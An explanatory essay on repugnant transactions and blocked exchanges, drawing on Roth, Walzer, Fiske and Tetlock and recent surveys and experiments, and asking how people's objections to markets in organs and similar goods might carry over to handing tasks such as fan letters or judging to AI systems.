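# Tasks people object to handing to machines, and how AI systems could recognise them

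## What does it mean for a task to be off limits to machines?

Most societies hold that some things, such as votes, verdicts and kidneys, should not be for sale. Many people similarly believe that a person should hear a confession, care for a child, sentence a defendant or write wedding vows, even if a machine could do the job better. Economists and philosophers have studied limits on what can be sold for decades. Research on limits to machine work is much newer and borrows many of its terms from that field.

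A 2024 television advertisement shows how such an objection arises. During the Paris Olympics, Google promoted its AI chatbot, Gemini, with a spot called "Dear Sydney". A father explains that his young daughter is a runner, like him, and a great fan of the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. He says he is "pretty good with words", but her fan letter has to be "just right", so he asks Gemini to help her write it and to mention that she plans to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record one day. Gemini drafts the letter. The advertisement drew an angry reaction online. In *The antithesis of the Olympics*, the NPR critic Linda Holmes (2024) complained that the girl is never involved in the process, and Shelly Palmer, a media professor at Syracuse University, called the spot one of the most disturbing commercials he had ever seen. Google replied that it had meant to show Gemini providing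 a "starting point" or an early draft, according to Axios' *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter* (2024). On 2 August, about a week after the first broadcast, Google dropped the spot from its Olympic rotation.

Nobody in the advertisement is obviously harmed. The father wants the letter, and Google is willing to provide a tool to write it. The people who complained would not have sent or received the letter. They may also have been a minority of viewers. The advertisement had tested well before it aired, and Webster (2024) reported in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* that the tracking firm System1 gave it 4.4 out of a possible 5.9, a good score compared with other Olympic advertisements.

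### Repugnant transactions and blocked exchanges

Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for his work on market design, has spent some twenty years studying exchanges of roughly this kind. He calls a transaction repugnant when willing parties want it and others think it should not be allowed, though it does those others no easily measured harm. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) opens with the example of horse meat. In 1998 Californians voted, by 60 to 40 percent, to ban its sale for human consumption, including in restaurants. The voters objected to other people eating it. The measure has nothing to do with food safety, and it does little to protect horses, since killing one remains legal in California unless the killer knows, or should know, that people will eat it. When Roth wrote, selling horse meat as pet food was apparently still legal.

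Repugnance is different from disgust. In a 2026 conversation with Thought Economics, Roth described disgust as a near-universal reaction that protects people from contamination. No legislature has had to ban drinks made from a stranger's saliva, because nobody would order one. Horse meat needed a ban because some Californians came from places where people enjoy eating it and would have bought it.

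Repugnance also differs from not wanting the thing oneself, because it includes an objection to other people having it. A vegetarian who doesn't mind a neighbour eating steak does not find meat-eating repugnant. The Californian voters did object to what other people ate, and they were willing to write that objection into the penal code. Similarly, someone who would never let a chatbot write a fan letter, but doesn't care whether other families do, has no repugnance toward the practice. Holmes did care what other families did, and told parents in general to sit down with the child instead.

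Still, few of the advertisement's critics asked for a law against machine-written fan letters, whereas Roth's definition covers what people think "should not be allowed". His 2007 essay leaves room for weaker objections. He writes that "repugnance" is exactly the right word for some of the transactions he lists, but that "distasteful", "undignified" or "unprofessional" would be more accurate for others. Objections to AI also range from mild disapproval to demands for prohibition, so a reader of any survey or news story on the subject has to work out how strong the reported objections are.

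The political philosopher Michael Walzer based his objection on justice. In *Spheres of Justice*, he uses the term "blocked exchange" for something a society holds must not be bought. His examples include human beings, votes, officials' decisions and criminal justice, according to a chapter summary, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019). Walzer is concerned about wealth governing parts of life that it should not; in Big Think's interview *Michael Walzer*, he said that the rich should not be able to buy justice in the courts or political influence. Blocked exchanges and repugnant transactions can overlap, as when someone bribes a judge, but an exchange can also be blocked without causing revulsion, or be repugnant without threatening anyone's equality.

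### From "may this be sold?" to "may this be given to a machine?"

Delegation means handing a task to a machine to perform in a person's place. Repugnance toward delegation is the view that a task should not be given to a machine, and people who are not involved in the task can hold this view as firmly as those who are. Roth raised the question in a February 2026 blog post titled *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* In a conversation with Thought Economics, he said the controversies he expects from AI include which decisions people will hand to machines and which they will want to keep.

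Much of the older structure carries over. Some parties want the arrangement, third parties object, and some claim that the thing loses its meaning when someone obtains it in the wrong way. Michael Sandel, another political philosopher, discussed wedding toasts in Boston Review as a case between friendship, which nobody can buy, and kidneys, which people could buy but are mostly not allowed to. A toast is supposed to express the speaker's own affection, and buying one from a professional writer raises doubt about whether it does. Holmes's complaint about the fan letter is similar. She wrote that a fan letter is a gift, valuable because it contains the child, misspellings and all.

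Roth observes that people who object to a repugnant transaction often cannot tell that it is happening unless somebody informs them. A horse steak on the next table, for example, looks like any other steak. The same problem carries over to tasks done by machines, since a well-written letter from a machine looks like one a person wrote.

Objections to handing a task to a machine concern who performs it rather than the price. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, write that voluntary exchanges become contested because of what people trade or because of the price. In "Dear Sydney", however, nobody objects to fan letters, and no one in the advertisement pays for this one. The objection is to Gemini writing it, so removing payment does not help as it can with a contested sale. Roth and his colleagues got around the widespread objection to buying kidneys by having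 two patients whose own donors do not match them swap donors. Nobody pays, and the arrangement has aroused very little of the hostility that kidney sales do. The fan letter has no equivalent remedy, because making Gemini's draft free would not make it more welcome to Holmes.

Opponents of organ sales fear that money will press poor people into giving up a kidney. That worry doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes letters, but giving tasks to machines raises other worries. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on why people react so strongly to bias in AI, traces some moral outrage to the sense of dehumanisation people feel when others assign to a computer an activity that seems to require something uniquely human. The paper emphasises decisions that ought to trouble whoever makes them, such as a judge's decision to send someone to prison. A machine that lacks inner experience can't be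 troubled, so passing the decision to it "seems like cheating", and the people who run the machine may escape guilt by putting the moral burden on the program. The paper also notes that robots moving boxes around a warehouse provoke less outrage than machines that take over mental work.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic study of what happens to output and wages as machines learn to do more, separates the share of tasks that machines could perform from the share that a society lets them perform. The second can stay below the first permanently if people decide to keep some work human. In the model, this restraint reduces output only slightly at first, while machines can do only a few things, but later the economy loses almost everything it could have produced. That result depends on the assumption that machines eventually become able to do nearly all work, but it shows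 why the reason behind a limit matters. A society may accept a growing loss of output to protect something it values, but it is less likely to do so because of a doubt about quality that has since gone away.

### Objections about performance and objections of principle

Simon Friis and James Riley, of Harvard Business School, designed a 2025 survey of Americans to separate performance-based objections, which fade once a machine does the task well and cheaply, from principle-based objections, which remain however well it performs. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they asked people about each occupation twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than a human and for less money. If people who had objected at first accepted the imagined AI, their objection had been about performance.

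People who hesitate to hand filing to a machine mostly worry that it will misfile things, so an accurate machine would resolve their objection. Objections to replacing clergy can instead rest on principle. Someone who thinks a machine has no business leading worship will still object even if its sermons are better and cheaper. Principle-based objections applied to only about one in eight occupations.

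Holmes's review contains one of each, starting with quality. She typed the father's prompt into Gemini and got back a letter that she found boring and obviously machine-made, with one spark of personality, which the father had supplied. A better model could resolve that complaint, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2024. She then argued that a fan letter doesn't need to be "just right", because its purpose is to express something, not to impress anybody. This second argument would still apply however much Gemini improved. If anything, a more polished letter would be worse, because it would contain less of the child's own expression.

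People often confuse the two, and not only when discussing AI. In his 2026 book, *Moral Economics*, Roth draws a similar line between opposition based on expected harm and opposition that does not depend on outcomes. He says that in most public debate, people move from one to the other without noticing. Philosophers and psychologists call a view consequence-insensitive if its holder would keep it even when the practice proved safe and beneficial. The label describes how a person holds a view, not whether the view is correct.

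Judges are a harder case than clerks or clergy. Administrative law judges and hearing officers come near the top of Friis and Riley's repugnance scale, just below clergy, childcare workers and marriage therapists. Yet *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* discusses the suggestion that if AI systems became demonstrably fairer than human judges, with less bias and less random variation, it might become untenable to leave many judicial decisions to people. The ranking and the suggestion could both be right, since people may feel strongly that a machine must not judge partly because the machines they know of make mistakes. A survey can ask respondents to imagine a flawless AI judge, but they have no experience of living under one, so an objection that looks principled today may turn out to have been about performance.

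### Who is objecting

People who object to a machine doing a task can have very different relationships to that task. The recipient is the person for whom someone does it, such as McLaughlin-Levrone in the case of the letter, the penitent in a confession, or the defendant in a trial. Roth's definition presupposes that everyone in the exchange is willing. If the recipient does not want a machine's work, or would not have wanted it had she known, that condition fails, and her objection is a more ordinary one about consent. That objection is also the easiest to settle, at least in principle, because someone can ask her.

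Roth mainly has in mind onlookers, who think an exchange is wrong even though they have no part in it. Holmes and Palmer were onlookers, and onlookers got the advertisement taken off the air. Their numbers are hard to judge from how loudly they object. Roth says that opponents of paying kidney donors feel very strongly, while the larger number of Americans who are mildly in favour seldom think about it. The same imbalance may explain how "Dear Sydney" could test well and then fail within days. Some onlookers also have a personal interest in the outcome. In his 2007 essay, Roth warns that interested parties sometimes use the language of repugnance to recruit allies who would not respond to a plain appeal to self-interest. A professional body that calls machine therapy degrading may be sincere, and may also be protecting its members' fees.

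A task can also be off limits by law, when legislators, voters or courts have turned an objection into a rule. The rule seldom matches the objection exactly. California's law covers restaurants and shops, and Roth points out that this is because they are easier to regulate than home kitchens, not because the law's supporters wanted to protect home cooking. Laws also don't track public opinion closely. Roth and his colleagues surveyed Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, whose laws on surrogacy, prostitution and kidney exchange differ widely, and found large majorities in all four for legalising surrogacy and kidney exchange. People can also object to something no law forbids, as with the fan letter. Someone could therefore read the law correctly and still misjudge what the public objects to, or judge the public correctly and be wrong about the law.

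### Why AI agents meet these limits directly

Until recently, such limits were mainly up to the people who used the machines, because a chatbot wrote text and a person decided what to do with it. As of 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, send messages, make purchases and take decisions on their users' behalf. An agent that manages someone's correspondence will eventually have to deal with a condolence note or an apology. An agent that screens job applicants will reject some who would have wanted a person to read their application.

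The agent also deals with the recipient, who may not know that a machine is involved and whom the user may not have thought about. A single AI system serves many households, so the way it handles fan letters affects all of them, while a father decides only for his own family. The father in the advertisement had a draft that he could have read to his daughter, let her cut by half, or thrown away so that she could write her own. An agent with the same request and access to his email can write the letter and send it before she sees it.

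## What makes people object to an exchange between willing parties?

Economists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why people want to stop others from buying and selling certain things. Their explanations are a reasonable starting point for working out which objections might also apply to handing tasks to machines.

Roth's 2007 essay lists markets in which some transactions are repugnant, or once were. The list includes slavery, prostitution, organ sales, ticket scalping, short selling and the sale of church offices. It also includes lending at interest, which most people outside the Islamic tradition no longer object to. Roth finds some regularities among these markets, although they seem to have little in common.

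### Gifts, payments and near-identical acts

People often accept something as a gift but reject it once somebody pays for it. Most people approve of interest-free loans and unpaid adoption, but many have disapproved of charging interest or paying a birth mother. The law sometimes makes the same distinction in odd places. When Roth wrote, a woman in Massachusetts or California could sell her eggs for fertilisation but could only donate them for research. Similarly, a dinner guest may bring wine or return the invitation, but a guest who offers to pay for the meal will probably not be invited again.

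Money does not have this effect on everyone. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation, but he told transplant surgeons in 2000 that treating organs as items of trade violates human dignity. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, an authority on Jewish law, held by contrast that someone who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed, even if he would never have given it away for free. Auerbach added that a community should examine its conscience if it lets a person become desperate enough to sell one.

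People also judge very similar acts differently. In dwarf tossing, a large person pays to throw a small one, often in a place that serves alcohol. After some French towns banned it, a man with dwarfism who made his living from it sued. He won at first, but in 1995 the French Council of State upheld the bans, ruling that the activity affronted human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". The committee sided with France. By contrast, Finland hosts a world championship in wife carrying, in which large men race over an obstacle course with small women on their backs and the winner traditionally receives the woman's weight in beer.

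Roth gives several more such pairs. A supplier who offers a kickback to a company's purchasing agent commits a crime, but an airline may give frequent flier miles to an employee who books flights with the company's money. In 2003 the US government dropped a plan for a prediction market on terrorism after senators denounced it, while prediction markets on other current events thrived. Few people anywhere mind crops altered by crossbreeding, but many reject crops altered with recombinant DNA. The crops are probably the closest of these cases to machine work, because people who accept a crossbred tomato but refuse a genetically engineered one are objecting to how it was made.

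Roth concludes that repugnance is hard to predict. People who tolerate one practice often object to a similar one.

### Objectification, coercion and the slippery slope

Roth sorts worries about payment into three classes. Objectification is the fear that putting a price on something turns it into an impersonal object, which it should not be. Coercion is the fear that a large payment leaves poor people with no real choice. The slippery slope is the fear that an acceptable sale will lead to unacceptable ones. Some critics of kidney sales, for instance, imagine lenders taking kidneys as collateral, or welfare offices counting a spare kidney among an applicant's assets.

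A 2006 dispute among transplant specialists illustrates the worry about coercion. One group proposed giving every living donor a fixed package of insurance, expenses, lost wages and $5,000 for pain and suffering. A critic replied that a chief executive would barely notice the money, but it could equal several months' pay for someone on the minimum wage. On this view, a payment meant to be fair to donors is unfair to the poorest of them. Some evidence from Iran, where living donors may receive money, supports the other side. Two writers on the Iranian system argue that the supply of paid strangers has reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate a kidney for nothing.

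Economists have standard replies to all three worries. Poorer workers already take dangerous jobs for pay, and few people think this makes them less human. A truly voluntary sale leaves both sides better off. Regulators can stop a market from spreading. Roth notes that many opponents find these replies unconvincing. He asks readers who are convinced to consider that most of the same arguments would also support letting a willing, well-informed person sell an eye, an arm or even a heart. Readers who object to that have some concern that the replies don't address.

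In *Repugnant transactions*, Erkut and Kübler (2026) let laboratory participants act as spectators who could prohibit a transaction. The spectators prohibited it more often when one party had limited agency, for example because that party had to accept any offer. The difference was larger when the transaction had severe consequences, and a separate study with written scenarios supported the main findings. People who want to stop an exchange are therefore responding at least partly to the position of the parties.

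### Applying one relationship's rules to another

The worries about payment don't explain why a dinner guest should not offer to pay. Nobody at the table is poor or under pressure. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, offer an explanation that covers this case. They argue that people run their relationships by four different sets of rules:

- Under communal sharing, members of a group give what they can and take what they need, and nobody keeps accounts.
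- Under authority ranking, people defer to those above them.
- Under equality matching, people take turns and return favours in kind.
- Under market pricing, people trade at a rate, such as a price or a wage.

The same meal can fall under any of these rules. A restaurant expects its customers to pay, but a mother who has cooked Thanksgiving dinner would be hurt if her child asked for the bill, because the child would be treating her like a restaurant. A colleague who invites someone to dinner expects an invitation in return. A guest at a presidential state dinner should offer neither money nor a return invitation.

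Fiske and Tetlock use the term "taboo trade-off" for an explicit comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions about a relationship and the values that come with it. Some comparisons are merely difficult, because people have no practice in making them, but others do damage simply by being made. Fiske and Tetlock describe this as "to compare is to destroy". They give the example of a mother who offers to nurse her sick child if the child signs a contract to repay her at $30 an hour, with interest, on reaching 21. Whatever the rate or the quality of the nursing, proposing the contract shows that she does not see the care as a mother should.

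People can object to an exchange even when no money is involved. In another of their examples, four people share a car pool and take turns to drive. A fifth person wants to join but proposes to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth, because her Mercedes is quieter and more comfortable than the other cars. The others could work out whether that rate is fair, but they will probably find the suggestion offensive anyway, because members of a car pool are expected to take equal turns, however comfortable their cars are.

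According to Fiske and Tetlock, people react worst when somebody applies market pricing to a communal relationship. The reverse bothers them much less and may even seem nice, as when a shopkeeper treats a customer like family.

Cultures disagree about which rules apply where. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will help build a house in return for food or beer and the promise of similar help later. An offer of wages would insult them, although the same people work for wages when they migrate elsewhere. This variation is the theory's main weakness as a tool for prediction. The four sets of rules do not determine where each one applies, so the theory can explain an offence only to somebody who already knows the local custom. When something new comes along, Fiske and Tetlock expect people to argue over which familiar case it most resembles.

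Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested part of this account in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Their first experiment compared how political activists of many persuasions reacted to two kinds of trade. Routine trades exchanged money for things that Americans legally buy, such as houses or a gardener's services. Taboo trades exchanged money for things they may not buy, such as body organs, babies, and the rights and duties of citizens. In this experiment and a second one, people responded to the taboo trades with moral outrage, which the researchers define as a mixture of harsh judgements of character, anger or contempt, and support for punishment. People also responded with moral cleansing, the researchers' term for acts that reaffirm the threatened value.

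The theory behind these experiments also predicts that just thinking about a forbidden trade will make a person feel tainted. Observers should also grow angrier the longer somebody considers one, even if he eventually refuses. The clearest support comes from a later experiment in the same series, which dealt with religion rather than trade. Christian fundamentalists engaged in moral cleansing after merely contemplating alternative versions of Bible stories. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that people who call a value infinite may still make choices that put a limit on it.

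### What 51 transactions have in common

Roth, and Fiske and Tetlock, worked mostly from chosen examples, so their explanations may not fit the whole range of things people find repugnant. In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021) instead gathered 51 disputed transactions and asked 1,554 people, in two studies, to judge how repugnant each one was and rate it on 21 other characteristics. These included how much anger or disgust it provoked, whether it harmed society and whether it affected the seller's dignity. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce the characteristics to five broader dimensions.

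The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the work took place, explains the five in a summary with the same title. Moral outrage combines anger and disgust with a lack of empathy for the people involved and a belief that the transaction harms society. Need for regulation is how much people want rules for the transaction. Incommensurability is how hard it is to express the thing's worth in money, which is close to what Fiske and Tetlock describe. Exploitation is the chance that the transaction takes advantage of disadvantaged people. Unknown risk is the chance that sellers face dangers they cannot foresee or fully understand.

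People disapproved most strongly of selling brides, votes and the right to hunt endangered animals. The more a transaction outraged people, the more they tended to want it regulated.

Of the five dimensions, incommensurability, exploitation and unknown risk are the most informative, because they are reasons a person might actually give for objecting. Outrage comes close to restating what needs explaining, since people who find a sale repugnant will naturally report anger and disgust at it. A wish for regulation is probably as much a result of repugnance as a cause. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, points out that two transactions can be equally repugnant for different reasons and so need different remedies. A government can protect vulnerable sellers if people fear exploitation, or reduce and explain the risks if people fear unknown risks. Evidence on unknown risk comes from *When money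 talks*, a study of paid clinical trials, in which people who expected more side effects from a trial also found it more repugnant. This is a correlation, so people who already disliked paid trials may have imagined more side effects.

Repugnance toward the 51 transactions was highly consistent between the two samples, so the ratings are unlikely to be noise or opinions invented on the spot. But both samples were British, and the results may not apply to other countries. The respondents considered trade in carbon emissions highly repugnant, for example, although it is legal in the United Kingdom. According to Roth, the American law that introduced tradable pollution permits in 1990 passed with relatively little public controversy.

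Individuals also disagree, even when the average is stable. *Who finds what repugnant and why?*, a conference abstract by the same researchers, reports that the whole set was more repugnant to respondents who hold some goods sacred, consider religion important, have conservative politics or judge acts by moral rules. It was less repugnant to those who value market efficiency. Both patterns appeared in both samples.

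### When the buyer is richer than the seller

Ratings can show that people who see exploitation also object, but not that one causes the other. Showing causation requires changing one feature of a transaction and keeping the rest the same. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* lists inequality, dignity and exploitation among the concerns people raise about paid organ donation and surrogacy. In *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026) tested whether inequality by itself increases opposition.

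The researchers recruited 1,073 people online in late 2025, half in the United States and half in nine European countries. Each person read short descriptions of a kidney sale, prostitution, paid surrogacy, loan sharking and a trade in waste between countries, along with the harmless sale of a coin collection. After each description, they were asked whether society should prevent the transaction, a question that closely follows Roth's definition.

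A poor seller who deals with a rich buyer is both poor and poorer than the buyer. To separate these two factors, Hild and Schmidhäuser randomly assigned people to one of three versions. Buyer and seller both earned about $101,000 a year in the first version and about $33,000 in the second. In the third, the buyer earned the higher amount and the seller the lower.

| Incomes of buyer and seller | Would prevent the kidney sale | Would prevent the exchange, average of the five disputed transactions |
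|---|---|---|
| Both high | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Both low | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| Buyer high, seller low | 44.8% | 42.7% |

Opposition to the kidney sale was 9.5 percentage points higher when the buyer and seller had unequal incomes than when both had high incomes, an increase of about 27%. Little of this increase comes from the seller's poverty. When both parties had low incomes, opposition was only about two points higher than when both had high incomes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It rose another seven points when the buyer was richer and the seller's income stayed the same.

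Inequality increased opposition in all five transactions, but for surrogacy and the waste trade the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. For loan sharking, most of the increase had already appeared when both parties were poor. The coin collection aroused almost no opposition in any version, so people were not objecting to every deal between a richer and a poorer person.

The experiment also varied the price of the kidney, and the results bear on Roth's worry about coercion. Opposition differed little between prices of $15,000 and $150,000 when the parties had equal incomes, but it was 10.5 points higher at the low price when the buyer was richer. People worried about coercion should want a small payment, as the critic of the $5,000 package did, while people worried about exploitation should want a large one. A regulator who caps payments to satisfy people worried about coercion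 may therefore anger those worried about exploitation.

One result fits the exploitation account less well. Hild and Schmidhäuser also described a rich seller and a poor buyer, and they expected people to mind this less, but people did not. The researchers suggest that respondents may have wanted to answer consistently because they saw this version next to the original. Inequality may also bother people whichever side it favours.

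Respondents also overestimated how many others objected. Averaged over all six transactions, about 33% of respondents wanted to prevent the exchange, but respondents guessed that about 44% did. An exchange can therefore look more widely condemned than it is, even to people who don't condemn it themselves. All of these answers concern imaginary people, and the participants came from an online panel that is younger and more educated than the general population.

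### Which of these drivers could apply to a machine?

All of this research concerns buying and selling. The experiments did not test which results might also apply when a machine performs a task, so sorting them on that basis is an inference. Later research on people's views of AI identified five qualities that predict how acceptable they find a particular use.

The wrong relationship rule seems likely to carry over to machines. The mother who bills her child for nursing offends people because she treats care as a service. A parent who leaves a sick child to a machine charges nothing, but may also seem to treat care as a service that only has to get done. An even closer parallel is the car pool, where the newcomer still had to take her turn although she had a better car. Likewise, a friend may still be expected to write his own letter of condolence even if a machine would write it better.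 People will still disagree about which familiar case applies. For example, a chatbot that drafts the letter resembles a printed sympathy card in some ways and a hired ghostwriter in others.

Incommensurability could also apply, even when no one pays anything. People usually hand over a task to save time or effort, which implies that they value the saving more than doing the task themselves. Few people mind that comparison when the task is filing, but some will find it offensive when the task is sitting with a dying parent, much as they would be offended by putting a price on it.

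Unknown risk also applies to machines, but it falls on whoever depends on the work, such as a patient or a defendant, rather than on the seller, as it did in the study of 51 transactions. Of the drivers, this one is the most similar to an objection based on performance, since a long safe record should weaken it.

Exploitation of the seller, like coercion by payment, requires somebody who needs the money. If a machine has no interests, people who object to a job only because it exploits the worker should welcome a machine taking it over. But the inequality that Hild and Schmidhäuser studied could return among the people who receive the work. If wealthy families hire human carers and poorer ones get machines, onlookers may object to the gap even if the machines do the job well.

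## How have the limits on what may be sold moved?

The list of things that people may not sell has both grown and shrunk over time. Lending at interest, for example, became legal and indentured servitude became illegal, and in American law the two changes eventually affected each other.

### Interest and indenture

Many societies once regarded charging interest on a loan as wrong, and some made it illegal. Charging interest is now routine in most places, though traces of the old objection survive. Roth's examples include Islamic banks and American state usury laws, which limit how much interest a lender may charge.

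Roth draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who rejected the idea that attitudes to lending and moneymaking softened simply because growing economies needed credit. Florence was the most capitalistic city of its time in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, yet Weber wrote that people there considered moneymaking ethically unjustifiable, or at best tolerable. In the backwoods of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, where money was so scarce that trade threatened to fall back into barter, Benjamin Franklin treated responsible lending and borrowing as a virtue. Two places are not much evidence, however, and the comparison does not explain what did change people's minds.

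Indentured servitude, by contrast, was once accepted and is now banned in the United States. A person who signed an indenture agreed to serve a master for a fixed period and could not withdraw. For generations, many Europeans paid for their passage to America this way. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which was aimed mainly at slavery, abolished both slavery and "involuntary servitude". Courts have read it as outlawing indentures too, even though servants entered them voluntarily. Roth adds that slaves in the United States were African while indentured servants were European, so changing views of racial discrimination do not directly explain why people turned against indentured servitude.

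In colonial America, courts could send people who failed to pay their debts to prison or into indentured servitude. As Americans came to object more to servitude and less to debt, legislators rewrote bankruptcy law to protect debtors as well as creditors.

### Life insurance

A life insurance policy puts a price on a life and pays out on a death, so it is easy to describe as a bet. According to *Markets and Morals* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015), such contracts were once illegal because people saw them as gambles against God. People now see them as a form of "institutionalized altruism". Roth cites the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's 1979 study of nineteenth-century America for the early resistance. The contract still pays out on a death, but a father who buys one can think of himself as doing his duty to his family instead of betting on his own death.

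The law also helped to separate insurance from gambling. Under "insurable interest" rules, the person who takes out a policy must have a reason to want the insured person to stay alive. In a 1911 Supreme Court case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. called a policy without such an interest "a pure wager" and warned that it gives the holder a motive for murder. In the same opinion, he described life insurance as one of the best recognised forms of investment and saving. It is therefore hard to tell how much of insurance's new respectability came from describing it differently and how much from forbidding the policies that most resembled bets.

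People raise the old objection again when a policy no longer fits the new description. Some investment funds buy life insurance policies from elderly or terminally ill people, who get cash while they are still alive. The fund profits when the seller dies, which critics find repugnant. The insurance industry lobbies against these funds, and Roth suggests it may be an interested party borrowing the language of repugnance. Life insurance for small children also still raises questions about the buyer's motives.

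### Kidney exchange

Payment for kidneys has stayed illegal almost everywhere. The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids giving "valuable consideration" for an organ, and *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) lists Iran as the only country that allows payment. The paper reports about 95,000 Americans waiting for a kidney and an average wait of around four and a half years. Several thousand people die each year because they cannot find a donor. Economists have estimated that payments of $15,000 to $30,000 would clear the waiting list within a few years.

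Kidney exchange, the donor swap that Roth and his colleagues helped to organise, reduces the shortage without payment. It relies on the fact that a healthy person can live with one kidney, and on the number of people who would give one to a relative but don't match. Suppose that Ana needs a kidney and has blood type A. Her husband Ben is willing to donate, but he has type B, so she cannot take his kidney. Carl, in another city, has type B and also needs a kidney, and his sister Dora is willing to donate but has type A. An exchange then works as follows:

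1. Each pair's doctors establish that the donor is healthy enough to give a kidney but cannot give it to the intended patient.
2. The exchange programme compares the two pairs and finds that Ben could donate to Carl and Dora could donate to Ana. Further tests confirm that the patients' immune systems would accept these kidneys.
3. Surgeons remove one kidney from Ben and one from Dora.
4. Carl receives Ben's kidney and Ana receives Dora's.

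Without the exchange, hospitals would have sent both donors home, and Ana and Carl would have stayed on the waiting list.

Ben gets something valuable for his kidney, a transplant for his wife. For years this left some doubt about whether the 1984 act allowed exchange. But nobody has to put a price on a kidney, and a person who is short of money has no financial reason to take part. So the exchange avoids the worries about objectification and coercion that payment raises, while the operations and the medical benefit are the same as if Ana and Carl had each bought a kidney.

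The reactions of doctors and legislators suggest that they accepted kidney exchange because it involved no payment. In November 2006 the *American Journal of Transplantation* published a report on a new kind of exchange in New England, in the same issue as the proposal to pay donors $5,000 and the critic's reply to it. The exchange drew no negative reaction. A year later Congress amended the 1984 act to make clear that its ban did not cover exchange. *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020) reports that the House of Representatives passed the amendment by 422 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. Around 30 percent of American living-donor kidney transplants now come from exchange, according to Thought Economics.

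Kidney exchange has since grown beyond pairs. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a stranger can start a chain, in which each patient's willing relative donates to the next patient. Some of these relatives donate only after their own family member has received a kidney, and economic models predict that many would back out. Roth told Thought Economics that they very rarely do.

The redesign did not satisfy everyone. After Europe's first exchange, between a German pair and a Swiss pair in Switzerland in 1999, German news media called the German surgeon an organ trafficker. When Roth and Wang wrote, German law still allowed living donation only within the immediate family, except in special cases. The rule is meant to prevent payment, but it also rules out nearly all exchanges.

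People have also objected to global kidney exchange, which matches patient-donor pairs across borders. One pair comes from a rich country, where the patient cannot find a compatible donor, and the other from a country such as the Philippines, where the patient has a willing donor but cannot afford the operation. A transplant costs much less than years of dialysis, so the rich country's health system can use its savings to pay for the foreign pair's surgery and later care. Nobody pays the donors, but opponents in Spain and elsewhere still won European regulations that forbid the practice, by analogy with organ trafficking. When a physician who directed transplantation policy at the World Health Organization told Roth that one such exchange had exploited the Filipino patient, Roth replied that the patient would otherwise have died.

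This dispute suggests that money was only part of what people disliked about kidney sales. Hild and Schmidhäuser's income experiment found that people object more to an exchange when one party is much richer than the other, which is still the case in an exchange between an American and a Filipino couple. Hild and Schmidhäuser suggest that designs that narrow the gap between the parties could reduce resistance.

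Another limit of kidney exchange is that it directly helps only patients who already have a willing donor. Roth told Thought Economics that his work on kidneys was "victory after victory in a war that we're losing", because diabetes and high blood pressure are adding patients faster than exchange adds transplants.

### What information changes

Kidney exchange did not change the public's view of payment. Elias, Lacetera and Macis tested whether people would accept payment if they knew more about the organ shortage, and *Understanding Repugnance* (2017) summarises several of their experiments. In one, about 3,500 Americans read a short text before saying whether they favoured regulated payments to organ donors or their families. In the control group, which read something unrelated, 52% supported payment. The others read about the shortage, the deaths and expense it causes, and several possible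 remedies, including payment. In this group, 72% supported payment. Women and men responded similarly, and conservatives responded only slightly less than liberals and moderates.

A text that changes opinions about paying for organs might do so by making people friendlier to markets in general. *Markets and Morals* tested this with 5,324 Americans recruited online in late 2014. Some participants read a textbook-style account of how markets benefit buyers and sellers, with no mention of organs. Because people may hide unpopular views, the researchers asked participants only how many statements on a list they agreed with. Some saw four harmless statements, and others saw the same four plus one supporting payment for organs. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support payment, without revealing any individual's view.

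Without any text, about 68% supported paying for organs. With the text praising markets, estimated support was ten percentage points lower, but the method is imprecise and a drop of that size could have been chance. The result is still good evidence that the text did not increase support.

Another group read about research finding that legalising indoor prostitution in one American state had reduced sexual violence and some sexually transmitted diseases. Their support for paying organ donors was 20 points lower, although the text contained nothing against organ payments. Most of the drop came from women, whose support fell from 69% to 37%. The researchers suggest that the text reminded women of stigma and oppression. It may also have changed which familiar case people compared organ payments to, which would fit Fiske and Tetlock's account of how people judge something new.

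Information about a specific problem does not always increase support either. When the same researchers gave people evidence in favour of legalising prostitution itself, overall support did not change, and women and religious people became less supportive. The strong result therefore comes from one case, in which many people may not have known how severe the shortage was. The text they read also described several remedies, including kidney exchange, so we cannot tell from the experiment which facts persuaded them.

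### Trading moral concerns against lives

In *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis measured how many lives it would take to outweigh a moral objection. They had roughly three thousand Americans choose between three ways of obtaining kidneys. In the first, donors received nothing. In the second, a public agency paid them $20,000 and allocated the kidneys by medical priority. In the third, the patient paid the donor $20,000. Participants rated each system on concerns such as exploitation, fairness and dignity, then chose between the systems several times as the researchers varied how many kidneys each would supply.

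The median respondent would accept payment by a public agency if it raised the annual supply by six percentage points, but would accept private payment only if it raised the supply by thirty percentage points. Concerns about fairness accounted for the difference.

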